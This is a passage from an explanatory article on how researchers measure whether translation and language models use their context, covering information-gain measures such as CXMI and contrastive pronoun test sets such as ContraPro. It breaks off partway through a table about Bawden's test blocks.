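# Measuring whether a model uses its context: information gain and contrastive test sets

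## What does it mean for a model to use its context?

A language model or translation model often receives context, which is text beyond the sentence or question it has to handle. A translation system may get the preceding sentences of a document along with the sentence to translate, and a chatbot may get a document from a search engine along with the user's question. The sentence or question itself is the source, and the translation or answer is the target. A reference is a target that someone, usually a human translator, has supplied as correct.

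A model may not use the context in its input. It can translate a sentence as if it stood alone, or answer a question from what it memorised in training, and often still be right. Since the late 2010s, researchers have developed two main ways to detect when a model ignores its context, mostly starting in machine translation, where the problem is easy to isolate.

### One English pronoun, three German ones

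German nouns have a grammatical gender, and a pronoun takes the gender of the noun it stands for. English "it" therefore becomes *er* for a masculine noun, *sie* for a feminine one and *es* for a neuter one. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "It could get tangled in your hair", where "it" is a bat mentioned in the previous sentence. The German word for bat, *Fledermaus*, is feminine, so the correct translation is *Sie könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen*. The sentence would still be grammatical with *Er* or *Es*, and only the noun in the previous sentence rules them out.

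The gender belongs to the German word, not the animal. Stojanovski, Krojer and colleagues (2020) point out in *ContraCAT* that a curtain can be *der Vorhang* (masculine) or *die Gardine* (feminine), so the right pronoun in the next sentence depends on which word the translator chose. For this reason, the context in such experiments often includes the earlier German sentences as well as the English ones.

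### How a model scores a text

A translation model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source, the context if there is one, and the target tokens so far. The same computation can score a text that somebody else wrote. A researcher feeds in the human translation and reads off, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The probability of the whole translation is the product of these numbers:

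$$P(y \mid x, C) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, C)$$

Here *x* is the source, *C* the context, *y<sub>t</sub>* the token at position *t* of the target, and *y<sub><t</sub>* all the target tokens before it. Leaving out *C* gives the probability without context.

Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A log-probability is zero when the model assigns the text a probability of 1, and it falls further below zero as the text becomes less probable. The unit is the nat for the natural logarithm and the bit for the logarithm to base 2. One bit is about 0.693 nats, and halving a probability lowers the log-probability by one bit.

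Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without context scores the first three words of the bat sentence like this:

| Word | Probability | Log-probability in nats | Log-probability in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sie* | 0.25 | −1.386 | −2.000 |
| *könnte* | 0.50 | −0.693 | −1.000 |
| *sich* | 0.80 | −0.223 | −0.322 |
| All three | 0.10 | −2.303 | −3.322 |

Cross-entropy is the same quantity with the sign reversed, averaged over a body of text. For these three words it is 2.303 / 3, or about 0.77 nats per word (1.11 bits). Strictly, it is an expectation over the whole distribution of texts, and researchers estimate it by averaging over a test set. A lower value means the model gave the references higher probability. Some papers average over words and others over sentences, so published figures may not be comparable.

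### Three claims

"The model uses its context" can mean several things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the output changes when the context changes. If we remove or replace the sentence about the bat, the model produces a different translation, or at least different probabilities. This is sensitivity. It is easy to test, but it doesn't show that the context improves the translation. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (Mohammed and Niculae, 2024) tested an English–German model that had been trained only on single sentences. Adding the five preceding sentences to each input lowered its score on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of translation quality, from 23.2 to 3.5.

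A stronger claim is that the model benefits from the context, meaning that the change favours the correct answer. For example, *Sie* becomes more probable relative to *Er* and *Es* once the bat is in the context. A correct answer alone doesn't establish benefit, because the model might have given the same answer without the context. *A Case Study on Context Encoding* (2023) found that translation models with a separate component for reading the context did well on pronouns even when that context was random text, so their correct answers could not have come from the noun in the preceding sentence.

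The strongest claim is that the change comes from the relevant part of the context, by the intended inference. Stojanovski and colleagues describe an idealised system that would first list the things "it" could refer to, leaving out people, then decide which of them it does refer to, and finally choose the German pronoun that matches the gender of the German noun. A model can benefit from context without doing this. Müller and colleagues give the example of a short dialogue, "What's with the door?", "It won't open", "Is it locked?" The German word for door, *Tür*, is feminine. A model that receives only one preceding sentence never sees *Tür*, but it does see *Sie geht nicht auf* ("It won't open") and can repeat the *sie* when it translates "Is it locked?" A person who walked in halfway through the conversation would probably do the same, but the correct answer doesn't prove that the model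 connected the pronoun to the door.

The supporting context is the words that determine the correct answer, here *Fledermaus* or *Tür*. Mohammed and Niculae argue for measuring a model's reliance on these words separately from its accuracy. Research on question answering has the same gap. According to *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), earlier studies established how often language models follow a supplied document but did not analyse which parts of it influenced the answer.

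### Shortcuts

The distinction matters because a model that is right for an unintended reason will go wrong when that reason no longer lines up with the correct answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. Its toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by location, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. For tests of context use, a shortcut is a rule that often gives the right answer without the inference the test is meant to require. There are three kinds to watch for with pronouns.

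A model can often choose the right word without using its context if one answer is much more common than the others. In the training data of Müller and colleagues, an automatic word aligner linked "it" to *es* in 33 per cent of cases, to *sie* in 8 per cent and to *er* in 6 per cent, with the rest going to other words. Among these three pronouns alone, *es* accounts for about 70 per cent, so a model that cannot see the preceding sentence will be right most often if it chooses *es*. Their baseline without context ranked the correct pronoun first in 85 per cent of the cases where *es* was right, 31 per cent of those where *sie* was right and 17 per cent of those where *er* was right, so a test set with only neuter nouns would have hidden its poor results on the other two pronouns.

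Another kind is a clue inside the sentence itself. Stojanovski and colleagues gave their model sentences such as "She unlocked it" with no noun for "it" to refer to. The model mostly fell back on *es*, but for this sentence it scored *sie* higher, presumably because the things people unlock are usually doors. Such a guess will often be correct in real text, even though the model made it without using the context. The same problem appeared in a 2015 shared task, where participants filled in missing pronouns in a translated text. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (Popescu-Belis, 2019) notes that strong language models could score highly on this task without translating anything. The word endings around the gap revealed too much about the missing pronoun, so later editions of the task supplied only dictionary forms.

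The last kind does draw on the context, but on a surface feature of it, such as which noun is nearest or which one is the grammatical object. If the sentence before were "A bat flew past the lamp", a rule that picks the nearest noun would choose *Lampe*, which is also feminine, so the model would write *sie* and be right by luck. Stojanovski and colleagues tested for such rules with pairs like "The cat ate the egg. It was big", where "it" could refer to either noun. Their model chose the object 72.3 per cent of the time, but the object in this template is also the nearer noun, so we can't tell which feature the model used. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large language models also become sensitive to surface features during fine-tuning, including whether a context is short, fluent and similar to the question. Similarity is a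 fair sign that a document is relevant, but a similar document may not answer the question.

### Why overall quality scores barely register context

Translating a test set with and without context and comparing the overall quality can miss the benefit of context. The usual quality score has long been BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences in the output also occur in a reference translation. Using *Er* instead of *Sie* in the bat sentence gets only one word out of seven wrong, and most sentences contain no word that depends on context in this way.

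Mohammed and Niculae counted the context-dependent pronouns in a standard English–German test set of TED talks from 2017 and found 180 among its 40,877 tokens, or roughly one in every 227. They used an automatic tagger introduced in *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021), which marks a pronoun when it has several possible translations and the noun it stands for lies outside the sentence. A system that got all 180 wrong could still share 99.6 per cent of its words with one that got them all right. The tagger also marked 569 tokens where a word should match its earlier translation, and 641 where the form of address (*du* or *Sie*) should stay consistent. Together with the pronouns, these make up at most 3.4 per cent of the text.

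A study of human translations also finds that the need for context is concentrated in small words. In *Which Tokens Need Context?*, Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2026) counted how many German words an automatic aligner linked to each English word, with and without the preceding English sentence. When that sentence was added, English pronouns lost 12.3 per cent of their links to the German translation, more than any other class of word, which suggests that the added sentence took over part of their role. But adding a randomly chosen sentence instead still reduced the pronouns' links by 7.4 per cent, so more than half of the effect may have little to do with relevance.

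As a result, a real improvement can fail to show up in BLEU. Mohammed and Niculae tested a model trained on several sentences at a time. When it was given five sentences of context instead of none, it scored the correct German pronoun highest on 58 per cent of items, up from 45 per cent, while its BLEU score on the TED talks went from 23.4 to 23.3.

BLEU can also make a model seem to use its context when it doesn't. The model with the best BLEU score in that comparison, 23.7, scored the same with the true context, random tokens or no context. Extra input during training can improve a model for reasons unrelated to its content. *Does Multi-Encoder Help?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that the component for reading context partly acts as a noise generator, and that some of the gains come from the noise making training more robust. *When and Why is Document-level Context Useful in Neural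 Machine Translation?* (2019) likewise conjectures that most of the improvement is regularisation, where the added input keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely.

A high correlation between BLEU and pronoun accuracy across systems does not show that BLEU can detect what context adds to any one system. Popescu-Belis cites an evaluation of the English–German systems in a 2018 competition, in which the two correlated at 0.91. But a better system tends to be better at most things, including the many pronouns that need no context. The correlation also seems not to hold across different types of model. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (Mohammed and Niculae, 2024) compared large language models with a small translation model. TowerInstruct 13B, a language model tuned for translation, scored 29.1 BLEU on the TED talks, while the small model scored 23.6. On film subtitles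 with ambiguous pronouns, however, TowerInstruct wrote the correct German pronoun in 32.2 per cent of cases and the small model in 56.2 per cent.

### Two families of measurement

One alternative is to look at probabilities instead of finished translations. The researcher scores the reference translation twice, once with the context and once without. For the bat sentence, the information gain is the increase in the log-probability of *Sie könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen* when the model is given the sentence about the bat. The average gain over a dataset is called CXMI, which *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2021) applied to context in translation. The method works on any text that comes with references, and nobody has to decide beforehand which words matter. However, it considers only the correct target. The context might raise the probability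 of *Sie* but raise that of *Er* even higher, at the expense of *Es*. The gain would then be positive even though a wrong pronoun had become the most probable.

The other family uses contrastive test sets, which pair each correct target with variants that only the context can rule out, such as the bat sentence with *Er* and with *Es*, and count how often the model scores the correct one highest. The best-known example is ContraPro, the set by Müller and colleagues that contains the bat sentence. Such a test directly measures performance on words that have little effect on BLEU, but it covers only the phenomena its makers chose, and a model can get items right by a shortcut. Scores have risen a good deal since the first sets appeared. Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, used an English–French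 set whose items come in matched versions, so that a model which ignores the context gets 50 per cent. GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, chose the correct pronoun in 97 per cent of cases, against 64 per cent for the older translation model NLLB-200. However, they asked the language models to name the better translation, which is a different task from assigning it the higher probability.

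## How is the information gained from context measured?

The information gain of a reference is its log-probability with the context minus its log-probability without it. The measure grew out of research on how hard it is to translate between particular languages. *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues, 2020) measured this difficulty by how much the source sentence helps a model predict the translation. It could not use BLEU, because languages spread the same content over different numbers of words. "I will have been programming" is five words in English but could be a single word in a language with enough verb endings, so a partly correct translation earns more credit in English.

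Their measure is called cross-mutual information (XMI), and it subtracts one cross-entropy from another:

$$\text{XMI}(X \to Y) = H_{LM}(Y) - H_{MT}(Y \mid X)$$

The first term comes from a language model that scores the target sentences *Y* without any source. The second comes from a translation model that also receives the source sentences *X*. The difficulty of the target language itself affects both terms, so subtracting removes it.

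Bugliarello and colleagues trained 40 systems on proceedings of the European Parliament, translating between English and 20 other languages in both directions. The English references had a cross-entropy of 154.2 bits per sentence without a source and 50.4 bits with the Spanish source, so the Spanish sentence supplied 103.8 bits. This difference, the XMI, separates the difficulty of translating from the difficulty of producing the target language. By this measure, translation was easier into Finnish than from Finnish into English, with an XMI of 98.0 bits compared with 92.1. BLEU was lower into Finnish, at 30.5 compared with 38.2 into English, because Finnish is harder to produce in the first place.

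### From the source to the context

*Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* applied the same subtraction to context. Both models now receive the source, and only one of them receives the context *C*. The result is conditional cross-mutual information, or CXMI:

$$\text{CXMI}(C \to Y \mid X) = H_{A}(Y \mid X) - H_{B}(Y \mid X, C)$$

*A* is the model without context and *B* the model with it. Researchers estimate both cross-entropies on a held-out test set, meaning texts that the model did not see in training. With *N* references, the estimate is the average information gain:

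$$\text{CXMI} \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{P_B(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}, C^{(i)})}{P_A(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)})}$$

Here is the calculation for a test set of three sentences, with invented numbers in bits:

| Reference | Words | Log-probability without context | Log-probability with context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sie könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen* | 7 | −14.0 | −12.5 | +1.5 |
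| A sentence that needs no context | 10 | −22.0 | −22.0 | 0.0 |
| A sentence for which the context is misleading | 13 | −30.0 | −30.3 | −0.3 |
| Average | 10 | −22.0 | −21.6 | +0.4 |

The CXMI averages 0.4 bits per sentence, but the whole benefit comes from one of the three sentences, the bat sentence. Its gain of 1.5 bits means that the context made the reference about 2.8 times as probable (2 to the power 1.5).

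Even a perfect model would give some single sentences a negative gain, like the one in the third row. Its average gain over all texts would be the true mutual information, which is never negative. CXMI can be negative because it depends on imperfect models. A model's cross-entropy is always at least as high as the true entropy of the text, so we can write each of the two terms as the true entropy plus an excess, *D*:

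$$\text{CXMI} = I(C; Y \mid X) + D_A - D_B$$

*I* is the information that the context holds about the target once the source is known. If both models were perfect, *D<sub>A</sub>* and *D<sub>B</sub>* would be zero and CXMI would equal *I*. In practice, CXMI also rises when the model without context is poor (a large *D<sub>A</sub>*) and falls when the model with context uses it badly (a large *D<sub>B</sub>*).

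### Why one model has to do both jobs

The 2021 paper uses a single model for both terms, so that only the input differs. If *A* and *B* were separately trained models, a difference between their scores might come from their architectures, training or random seeds.

Using one model isn't enough if it has only been trained for one of the two conditions. Mohammed and Niculae's sentence-level model, whose BLEU score collapsed when they added five preceding sentences, also had a CXMI of −2.10. The model had never received such long inputs, so *D<sub>B</sub>* was very large, and the negative CXMI doesn't show that the added sentences contained no useful information. Conversely, a model that always had context in training would do badly without it, which would make the gain look bigger than it should.

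The 2021 paper solves this by supplying a random number of preceding sentences with each training example, so the same model learns to work with any number in the range. The paper gives the range as one to four but also states that the model learns to translate without context. Later studies explicitly include zero. *When Does Translation Require Context?* used zero to three sentences, and Mohammed and Niculae used zero to five.

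### What the 2021 experiments found

The researchers trained small encoder–decoder models, in which one component encodes the input and another generates the translation, on about 200,000 sentences of TED talks (IWSLT 2017) for each of two language pairs, English–German and English–French. They also trained a larger version on 82 million English–German or 104 million English–French sentence pairs from the web, then fine-tuned it on the talks. In each setting, one model received up to four preceding English sentences and another up to four preceding sentences of the translation.

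CXMI increased most with the first sentence of context. More target-side context brought smaller and smaller increases, and more source-side context could reduce the gain. Libovicky (2021), in *Machine Translation Weekly 79*, suggests that a long context contains too much information for such a weak training signal.

Target-side context was slightly more useful than source-side context. One likely reason is that only the target side shows which German noun the translator chose. Pretraining widened the difference, since the pretrained model gained more from the target side than the small model did but almost nothing from the source side.

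These results come from models much smaller than current language models and trained on one kind of text. They show that a model that can take four sentences of context may get most of its benefit from one, but a large language model trained on long documents may behave differently.

### Training a model to use more context

The same paper proposed context-aware word dropout to raise the gain. This method replaces random words in the current source sentence with a placeholder during training but leaves the context intact, which makes the source less reliable and encourages the model to use the context. In one of the paper's examples, "The Church is merciful" comes before "It always welcomes the misguided lamb". The German word for church, *Kirche*, is feminine, so "It" should become *Sie*. A context-aware model trained without word dropout wrote *Es*, while the model trained with it wrote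 *Sie*.

For models with target-side context, CXMI rose with the share of source words masked in training, at every context length. Masking was switched off for the test, so the higher gain isn't simply a result of missing source words. CXMI is the difference between a model's performance with and without context, so it could also have risen because the model became worse without context. This is unlikely, because masking also improved the BLEU scores of models that never received any context.

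That improvement also makes it harder to attribute better translations to the context. Masking a tenth of the source words raised the BLEU score of a small English–German model with one sentence of target context from 26.60 to 27.36, but it raised the context-free baseline slightly more, from 26.36 to 27.26. Accuracy on ContraPro is better evidence, because masking words cannot help a context-free model find the noun. With a fifth of the words masked, the small model's accuracy rose from 57.4 to 60.7 per cent, and that of the pretrained version from 76.8 to 77.5 per cent.

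Word dropout did less well in a later test. *You Are What You Train* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a public English–German model and found no improvement on gender or formality. It did help with auxiliaries, such as the "did" in "I did", which often need a full verb in the other language. On a multilingual model, average accuracy on auxiliaries rose by at most 0.97 percentage points, and formality got worse. These tests measured the translations, not CXMI, so they don't contradict the 2021 finding that word dropout raises the gain, but they suggest that a higher gain may bring little practical benefit.

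### The gain of one sentence or one word

CXMI is an average over a dataset, so it can't show where the context matters. *When Does Translation Require Context?* therefore defines a pointwise version, P-CXMI, which is the information gain of a single sentence:

$$\text{P-CXMI}(y, x, C) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

Since the model scores a translation word by word, each word has a gain of its own:

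$$\text{P-CXMI}(i, y, x, C) = \log \frac{P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, C)}{P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)}$$

The word gains add up to the sentence gain. Suppose the context about the bat raises the probability of *Sie* from 0.25 to 0.75. The gain of this word is log<sub>2</sub> 3, about 1.585 bits. The whole sentence gained 1.5 bits, so the gains of the other six words must add up to about −0.085 bits.

In both conditions, the model scores each word given the preceding words of the reference, so the gain tends to concentrate on the first word that reveals a choice. If a later word also had to be feminine, the model could often infer that from *Sie*, even without the context that mentions the bat. The later word would then show little gain, even though it depends on the same noun.

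Maka and colleagues used word gains to choose training examples. They ranked each example by its largest word gain, reasoning that a single context-dependent word is enough to make the context necessary. Fine-tuning the multilingual model on the top 10,000 examples per language direction raised accuracy by up to 5.8 percentage points for auxiliaries and 1.9 for gender, but lowered BLEU by half a point. So a model does seem able to learn to use context from words with high gains.

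### Searching for phenomena that need context

Before 2021, researchers who built test sets had to decide in advance which phenomena to include, usually from their knowledge of the languages. *When Does Translation Require Context?* instead used the gain to look for phenomena in translation from English into 14 languages: Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hebrew, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. For each language, the researchers trained a small model on 113,711 sentences from TED talks, with up to three preceding target sentences as context. They then computed the gain of every word in a test set of 3,385 sentences.

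They first averaged the gain for each part of speech, which revealed some patterns. In German, for instance, singular second-person pronouns averaged a gain of 0.226, against 0.005 for all words, because English "you" does not show whether to use the familiar or the polite form. They then looked at individual vocabulary items with high average gains. Finally, they took the single occurrences of words with the highest gains and read each in its sentence, which can reveal patterns that depend on sentence structure rather than on any particular word.

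The search confirmed several phenomena that earlier test sets had covered, including pronouns, formality, consistent word choice and ellipsis (the omission of words that the reader can infer). It also found verb forms, which earlier sets had missed. English has one simple past form where Spanish has several. In one example, a speaker mentions how many people worked for Louis XIV and continues, "They made his silly outfits". "Made" could describe one occasion or a habit. The Spanish translation uses *hacían*, the form for a habit, which the preceding sentence supports.

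With this method, people still have to recognise a pattern in the list of words, although they don't have to think of it beforehand. The method also finds only phenomena for which the model already benefits from context. If the small models could not handle a phenomenon even when the context included the right sentence, the words involved would show no gain and the researchers would probably overlook it.

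### The MuDA taggers

The researchers turned their findings into the Multilingual Discourse-Aware benchmark (MuDA), a set of programs that mark context-dependent words in any translated text. The taggers don't use the gain. They apply rules:

- For consistent word choice, they mark a word when the same pair of source and target words has already occurred at least three times in the document.
- For formality, they mostly use lists of familiar and polite words, and mark one when a word of the same level has appeared earlier.
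- For verb forms, they mark a verb whose form English does not distinguish, if another verb in that form has appeared earlier in the document.
- For ellipsis, a trained classifier finds English sentences with omitted words. The tagger then looks for a word in the translation that has no English counterpart in the sentence but has occurred before.

The pronoun tagger works as the previous section described. Native speakers checked the tags on 50 passages in each of eight languages. At least 88 per cent of the tags were correct for every phenomenon except ellipsis, where the figure ranged from 26 per cent in Korean to 78 per cent in Chinese. The check did not measure how many context-dependent words the taggers missed.

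Tagged words had a higher gain than other words overall, but the averages vary a good deal. The table gives the average gain per word for four of the languages, with a dash where the tagger does not cover a phenomenon:

| Words | German | Spanish | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Pronouns | 0.068 | −0.002 | 0.055 | – |
| Formality | 0.038 | 0.077 | 0.040 | 0.107 |
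| Verb form | – | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.065 |
| Consistent word choice | 0.003 | 0.011 | −0.001 | −0.002 |
| Ellipsis | −0.053 | −0.111 | 0.055 | −0.020 |

Formality stands out for its high gain in all four languages. Consistent word choice shows almost no gain, which may mean that the source word is usually enough to predict the translation, or that the models don't use their earlier translations of it. The gain alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The negative values for ellipsis are hard to interpret because so many of the tags are wrong.

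Because the taggers need only finished translations, they also work on commercial systems. The researchers tested DeepL in April 2021, once with whole documents and once with each sentence on its own. For German pronouns, its F-measure was 0.61 on single sentences and 0.71 on whole documents. This score combines the share of expected words that appear in the output with the share of words produced that were expected. The researchers' own small models improved significantly with context on some phenomena, such as formality, but not on verb forms or consistent word choice.

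### Speakers, scenes and images as context

The context in the formulas can be something other than a preceding sentence. In *Context-aware Neural Machine Translation for English-Japanese Business Scene Dialogues*, Honda, Fernandes and Zerva (2023) also gave their model labels. One label showed whether a preceding line came from the same speaker as the current one, and another gave the scene, such as a phone call or a meeting. Both can matter in Japanese, where the choice of verb often depends on who is talking to whom. They measured a label's effect by comparing the model's scores with and without it. The scene label gave a positive gain at every context length, but the speaker label helped only when the context was a single sentence.

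The gain from the preceding lines themselves rose from 0.32 with one English line to 0.39 with four, and from 0.65 to 0.88 for lines of the Japanese translation. But translation quality hardly rose with the gain. On COMET, a quality score computed by a trained model, the system scored 0.725 without context, 0.727 with four English lines and 0.710 with four Japanese ones, even though the Japanese lines gave the larger gain. The best score, 0.740, came from two English lines together with both labels.

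The gain can track translation quality more closely when researchers look at individual sentences. *A Context-aware Framework for Translation-mediated Conversations* (2024) tested TowerChat, a large language model for translating conversations. Context improved its translations where the gain of the reference translation was positive and made them worse where it was not. *Improving Visual Sensitivity of LLMs on Multimodal Machine Translation* (2026) uses an image as the context and computes the gain of each word to find the words that depend on the image. This still requires a model that can translate without the image.

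### What the measurement requires

Libovicky calls the method extremely easy to use, and the calculation is simple. But it requires the probabilities that the model assigns to a text it did not write, which a service that returns only its own translations does not provide. The method also needs a reference translation, so the result depends on one translator's choices. Context can help a model produce a good translation that differs from the reference, and the gain may then be zero or negative. *A Context-aware Framework for Translation-mediated Conversations* also uses a variant that needs no reference and compares the log-likelihoods of two translations by the model, one produced with context and one without.

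A published gain is hard to interpret without its unit. The three invented sentences above have an average gain of 0.4 bits per sentence, but only 0.04 bits per word, because they contain 30 words in total. Dividing each sentence's gain by its length before averaging gives 0.064. The 14-language study presumably divided its sentence gains by length too. It reports an average of 0.073 over Arabic sentences and 0.075 over Arabic words, but if a sentence's gain were the sum of its word gains, as in the formula, the first figure would be many times the second. Honda and colleagues warn that their gain for Japanese honorifics, 0.05 to 0.07, is an average per honorific word and cannot be compared with their gains per sentence.

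Values from different models may not be comparable, even in the same unit. Mohammed and Niculae look mainly at whether CXMI is positive or negative, because models with different numbers of parameters learn different probability distributions. On English–German TED talks, CXMI was +0.014 for their model that reads context and source as one input, and −0.002 for their model with separate encoders. By their rule, context helped the first model slightly and did not help the second, but we can't tell from these values how much better the first is at using context. The rule also casts some doubt on the 2021 comparison between small and pretrained models. The finding that the first sentence of context matters most is safer, because it comes from comparing one model with itself.

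## How does a contrastive test set measure context use?

In a contrastive test, the model doesn't translate anything. It scores the reference and each of its wrong variants with the same source and context, and the item counts as correct only if the reference comes out on top:

$$\log P(y \mid x, C) > \max_k \, \log P(y'_k \mid x, C)$$

Here *y* is the reference and the *y′<sub>k</sub>* are its variants. Contrastive accuracy is the share of items for which this holds. The bat sentence has two variants, and with invented numbers in bits the scores might look like this:

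| Candidate | With the bat in the context | Without context |
|---|---|---|
| *Sie könnte sich …* (reference) | −12.5 | −14.0 |
| *Er könnte sich …* | −16.6 | −15.5 |
| *Es könnte sich …* | −14.9 | −12.8 |

With the context, the reference scores 2.4 bits higher than *Es*, so the model gets the item right. Without the context, *Es* scores higher and the model gets the item wrong. The result depends only on which scores higher, so a margin of a hundredth of a bit counts as much as a margin of ten bits.

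Müller and colleagues stress that a correct item shows only that the model assigns the reference a higher probability than the variants. Some other translation could be more probable still, so the model may not produce the reference when it has to translate. The model also receives human translations of the preceding sentences as context, while in real use it would have to rely on its own translations.

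Ataee and colleagues put both candidate translations in one prompt and asked language models to name the better one. A model can then compare them directly, which it can't do under the scoring rule because each candidate is scored separately.

### Why the variants differ so little

The probability of a sentence depends mostly on factors unrelated to context. Long sentences are less probable than short ones, and sentences about rare things are less probable than sentences about common ones. If the wrong variant were an entirely different sentence, these factors would usually determine which variant scored higher. When the variants differ in only one word, such as a pronoun, the words before it get the same scores in both, so those scores cancel out. The scores of the words after it can differ slightly, because they depend on that word.

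*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version of this argument for grammar. It treats the probability of a sentence as the product of two influences: how likely anyone is to express that message and whether the sentence expresses it grammatically. The message can easily outweigh the grammar. For example, the language model GPT-2 gives a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Comparing two sentences with nearly the same message removes most of the message's influence.

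Hu and colleagues tested the argument on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The log-probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, though generally less so when the two differed more in meaning. On the English pairs, the models preferred the grammatical sentence about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then pooled the sentences without regard to pairs and measured the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. It never exceeded 75 per cent, even after corrections for length and word frequency. The gap is in the predicted direction, but it is modest, and the pooled data included some sentences that had no partner.

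In translation, the wrong variants are usually grammatical too, but the context makes them wrong. They have to be as fluent as the reference, or the model could reject them without using the context. So when Müller and colleagues swapped a pronoun, they also changed any possessive that had to agree with it.

The context also has to be necessary, and a contrastive format doesn't guarantee that. The format comes from test sets for single sentences. *Why Self-Attention?* (Tang, Müller and colleagues, 2018) used two of these, Lingeval97 and ContraWSD, to compare types of translation model. Lingeval97 has over 97,000 English–German pairs with errors such as a plural verb after a singular subject. ContraWSD replaces the translation of an ambiguous German noun with a translation of another of its meanings. *Absatz*, for example, can mean a heel or a paragraph, but if a touch of the spurred *Absatz*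 makes a horse rear, the sentence alone is enough to tell that it means a heel. *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (Post and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2023) found that a model without any context beyond the sentence scored 97.0 per cent on ContraWSD.

Even with perfectly matched variants, the model's prior for the swapped words does not cancel out. In the table above, *Es* scores highest without context because it is the more common translation of "it". Test designers have dealt with this either by balancing the correct answers across the whole set or by reusing each sentence in contexts that call for different answers.

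### ContraPro: 12,000 items from film subtitles

ContraPro takes the first approach. Müller and colleagues extracted its items automatically from a collection of film and television subtitles. They ran a word aligner, parsers for both languages, and coreference resolvers, which are programs that group the expressions referring to the same thing. They kept a sentence pair only if it passed these filters:

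- The English sentence contains "it", and the German one contains *er*, *sie* or *es* as a third-person singular pronoun.
- The aligner links these two pronouns to each other.
- Both pronouns belong to a chain of expressions that refer to the same thing.
- The nouns they refer to are also aligned with each other.

Coreference resolvers make many mistakes, so the researchers deliberately used filters that discarded most candidates. They then drew 4,000 of the remaining candidates at random for each pronoun. Each item has two wrong variants.

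The filter for *es* was looser than the others because it used only the English resolver. The German resolver could not handle *es*, which often refers to a whole clause or to nothing, as in "it is raining".

Balancing the pronouns means that *er*, *sie* and *es* are each correct in a third of the items. A model that picks among them with any fixed probabilities, regardless of the sentence, then has an expected accuracy of 33.3 per cent, because its accuracy is a third of the sum of the three probabilities, which is one. The same is true of a model that always chooses *es*.

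### The score a model can reach without context

A good translation model without context should do better than 33.3 per cent, because 2,400 of the 12,000 items have the noun in the same sentence as the pronoun. If the model gets all of these right and guesses on the other 9,600, its accuracy is:

$$\frac{2{,}400 + 9{,}600 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{12{,}000} = \frac{5{,}600}{12{,}000} \approx 46.7\%$$

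Published results for models without context are close to this. Müller and colleagues report 44 per cent for a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, and 47 per cent for a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Mohammed and Niculae's model scored 45 per cent without the preceding sentences.

The match is partly a coincidence, however. The two models by Müller and colleagues scored only 57 and 70 per cent when the noun was in the same sentence, but they made up for it by scoring 41 per cent on the other items, where guessing should give 33.3. A preference for *es* can't explain why they did better than guessing, since *es* is correct in only 32.6 per cent of those items.

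Some of the difference probably comes from clues inside the sentence, like the verb in "She unlocked it", and some likely comes from items that don't need context. Wicks and Post (2023), in *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production*, applied stricter filters and newer tools to ContraPro, which rejected half of it, including roughly a quarter of the *er* and *sie* items but more than three-quarters of the *es* items. Many of the rejected sentences were like "It was your duty", where "it" doesn't stand for a noun and *es* is the natural choice whatever came before. The newer filters make mistakes too, so not every rejected item is faulty, but the pattern fits the looser extraction of *es*.

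Because of the same imbalance, the recurrent model without context scored higher when the noun was further away, with 38 per cent at a distance of one sentence and 67 per cent at more than three. The correct answer is *es* for 27 per cent of the items at one sentence and 75 per cent of those beyond three, so a model that favours *es* does better as the distance grows.

So 46.7 per cent is a guide to what a model might score without context, not a limit. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt trained a much larger sentence-level model that scored 50.0 per cent. A ContraPro score means little until we compare it with that of a similar model without context, preferably on the 9,600 items where the noun is in an earlier sentence. On those items, the best context-aware model in the original study scored 58 per cent, against 41 for the baseline. It also scored higher on the items with the noun in the same sentence,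 65 per cent against 57, and the overall accuracy combines both gains.

### Bawden's blocks: one sentence, several contexts

Bawden, Sennrich and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Discourse Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, built their items by hand, inspired by real subtitles, so that the score without context would be known exactly. Their pronoun set has 50 blocks of four items each, for translation from English into French. In one block, the English is always "Oh, I hate flies. Look, there's another one!" followed by "Don't worry, I'll kill it for you." The candidates are also the same each time, *T'inquiète, je la tuerai pour toi* and the same sentence with *le*. Only the French translation of the preceding sentence changes:

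| Translation of "flies" in the French context | Gender | Correct pronoun |
|---|---|---|
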